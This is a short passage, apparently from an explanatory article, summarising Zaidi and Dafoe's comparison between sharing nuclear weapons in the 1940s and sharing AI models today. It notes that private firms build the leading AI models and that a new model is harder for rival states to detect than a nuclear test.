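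Governments also owned the nuclear programmes of the 1940s, so Truman could have offered American bombs without asking a company. Private firms now build the leading AI models, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect them to keep developing AI whatever governments do. If a president shared a firm's model, the firm might train a better one within months, so the rival would have to judge the firm's plans as well as the president's.

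The nuclear cases may make reassurance look easier than it would be with AI. States can detect a nuclear test from abroad and count missile silos from space, but they cannot see a new model in a laboratory. Zaidi and Dafoe also note that negotiations over atomic bombs began only after the world had seen what the bombs did to two cities. Governments may have to decide whether to share AI before they agree on how dangerous it is.
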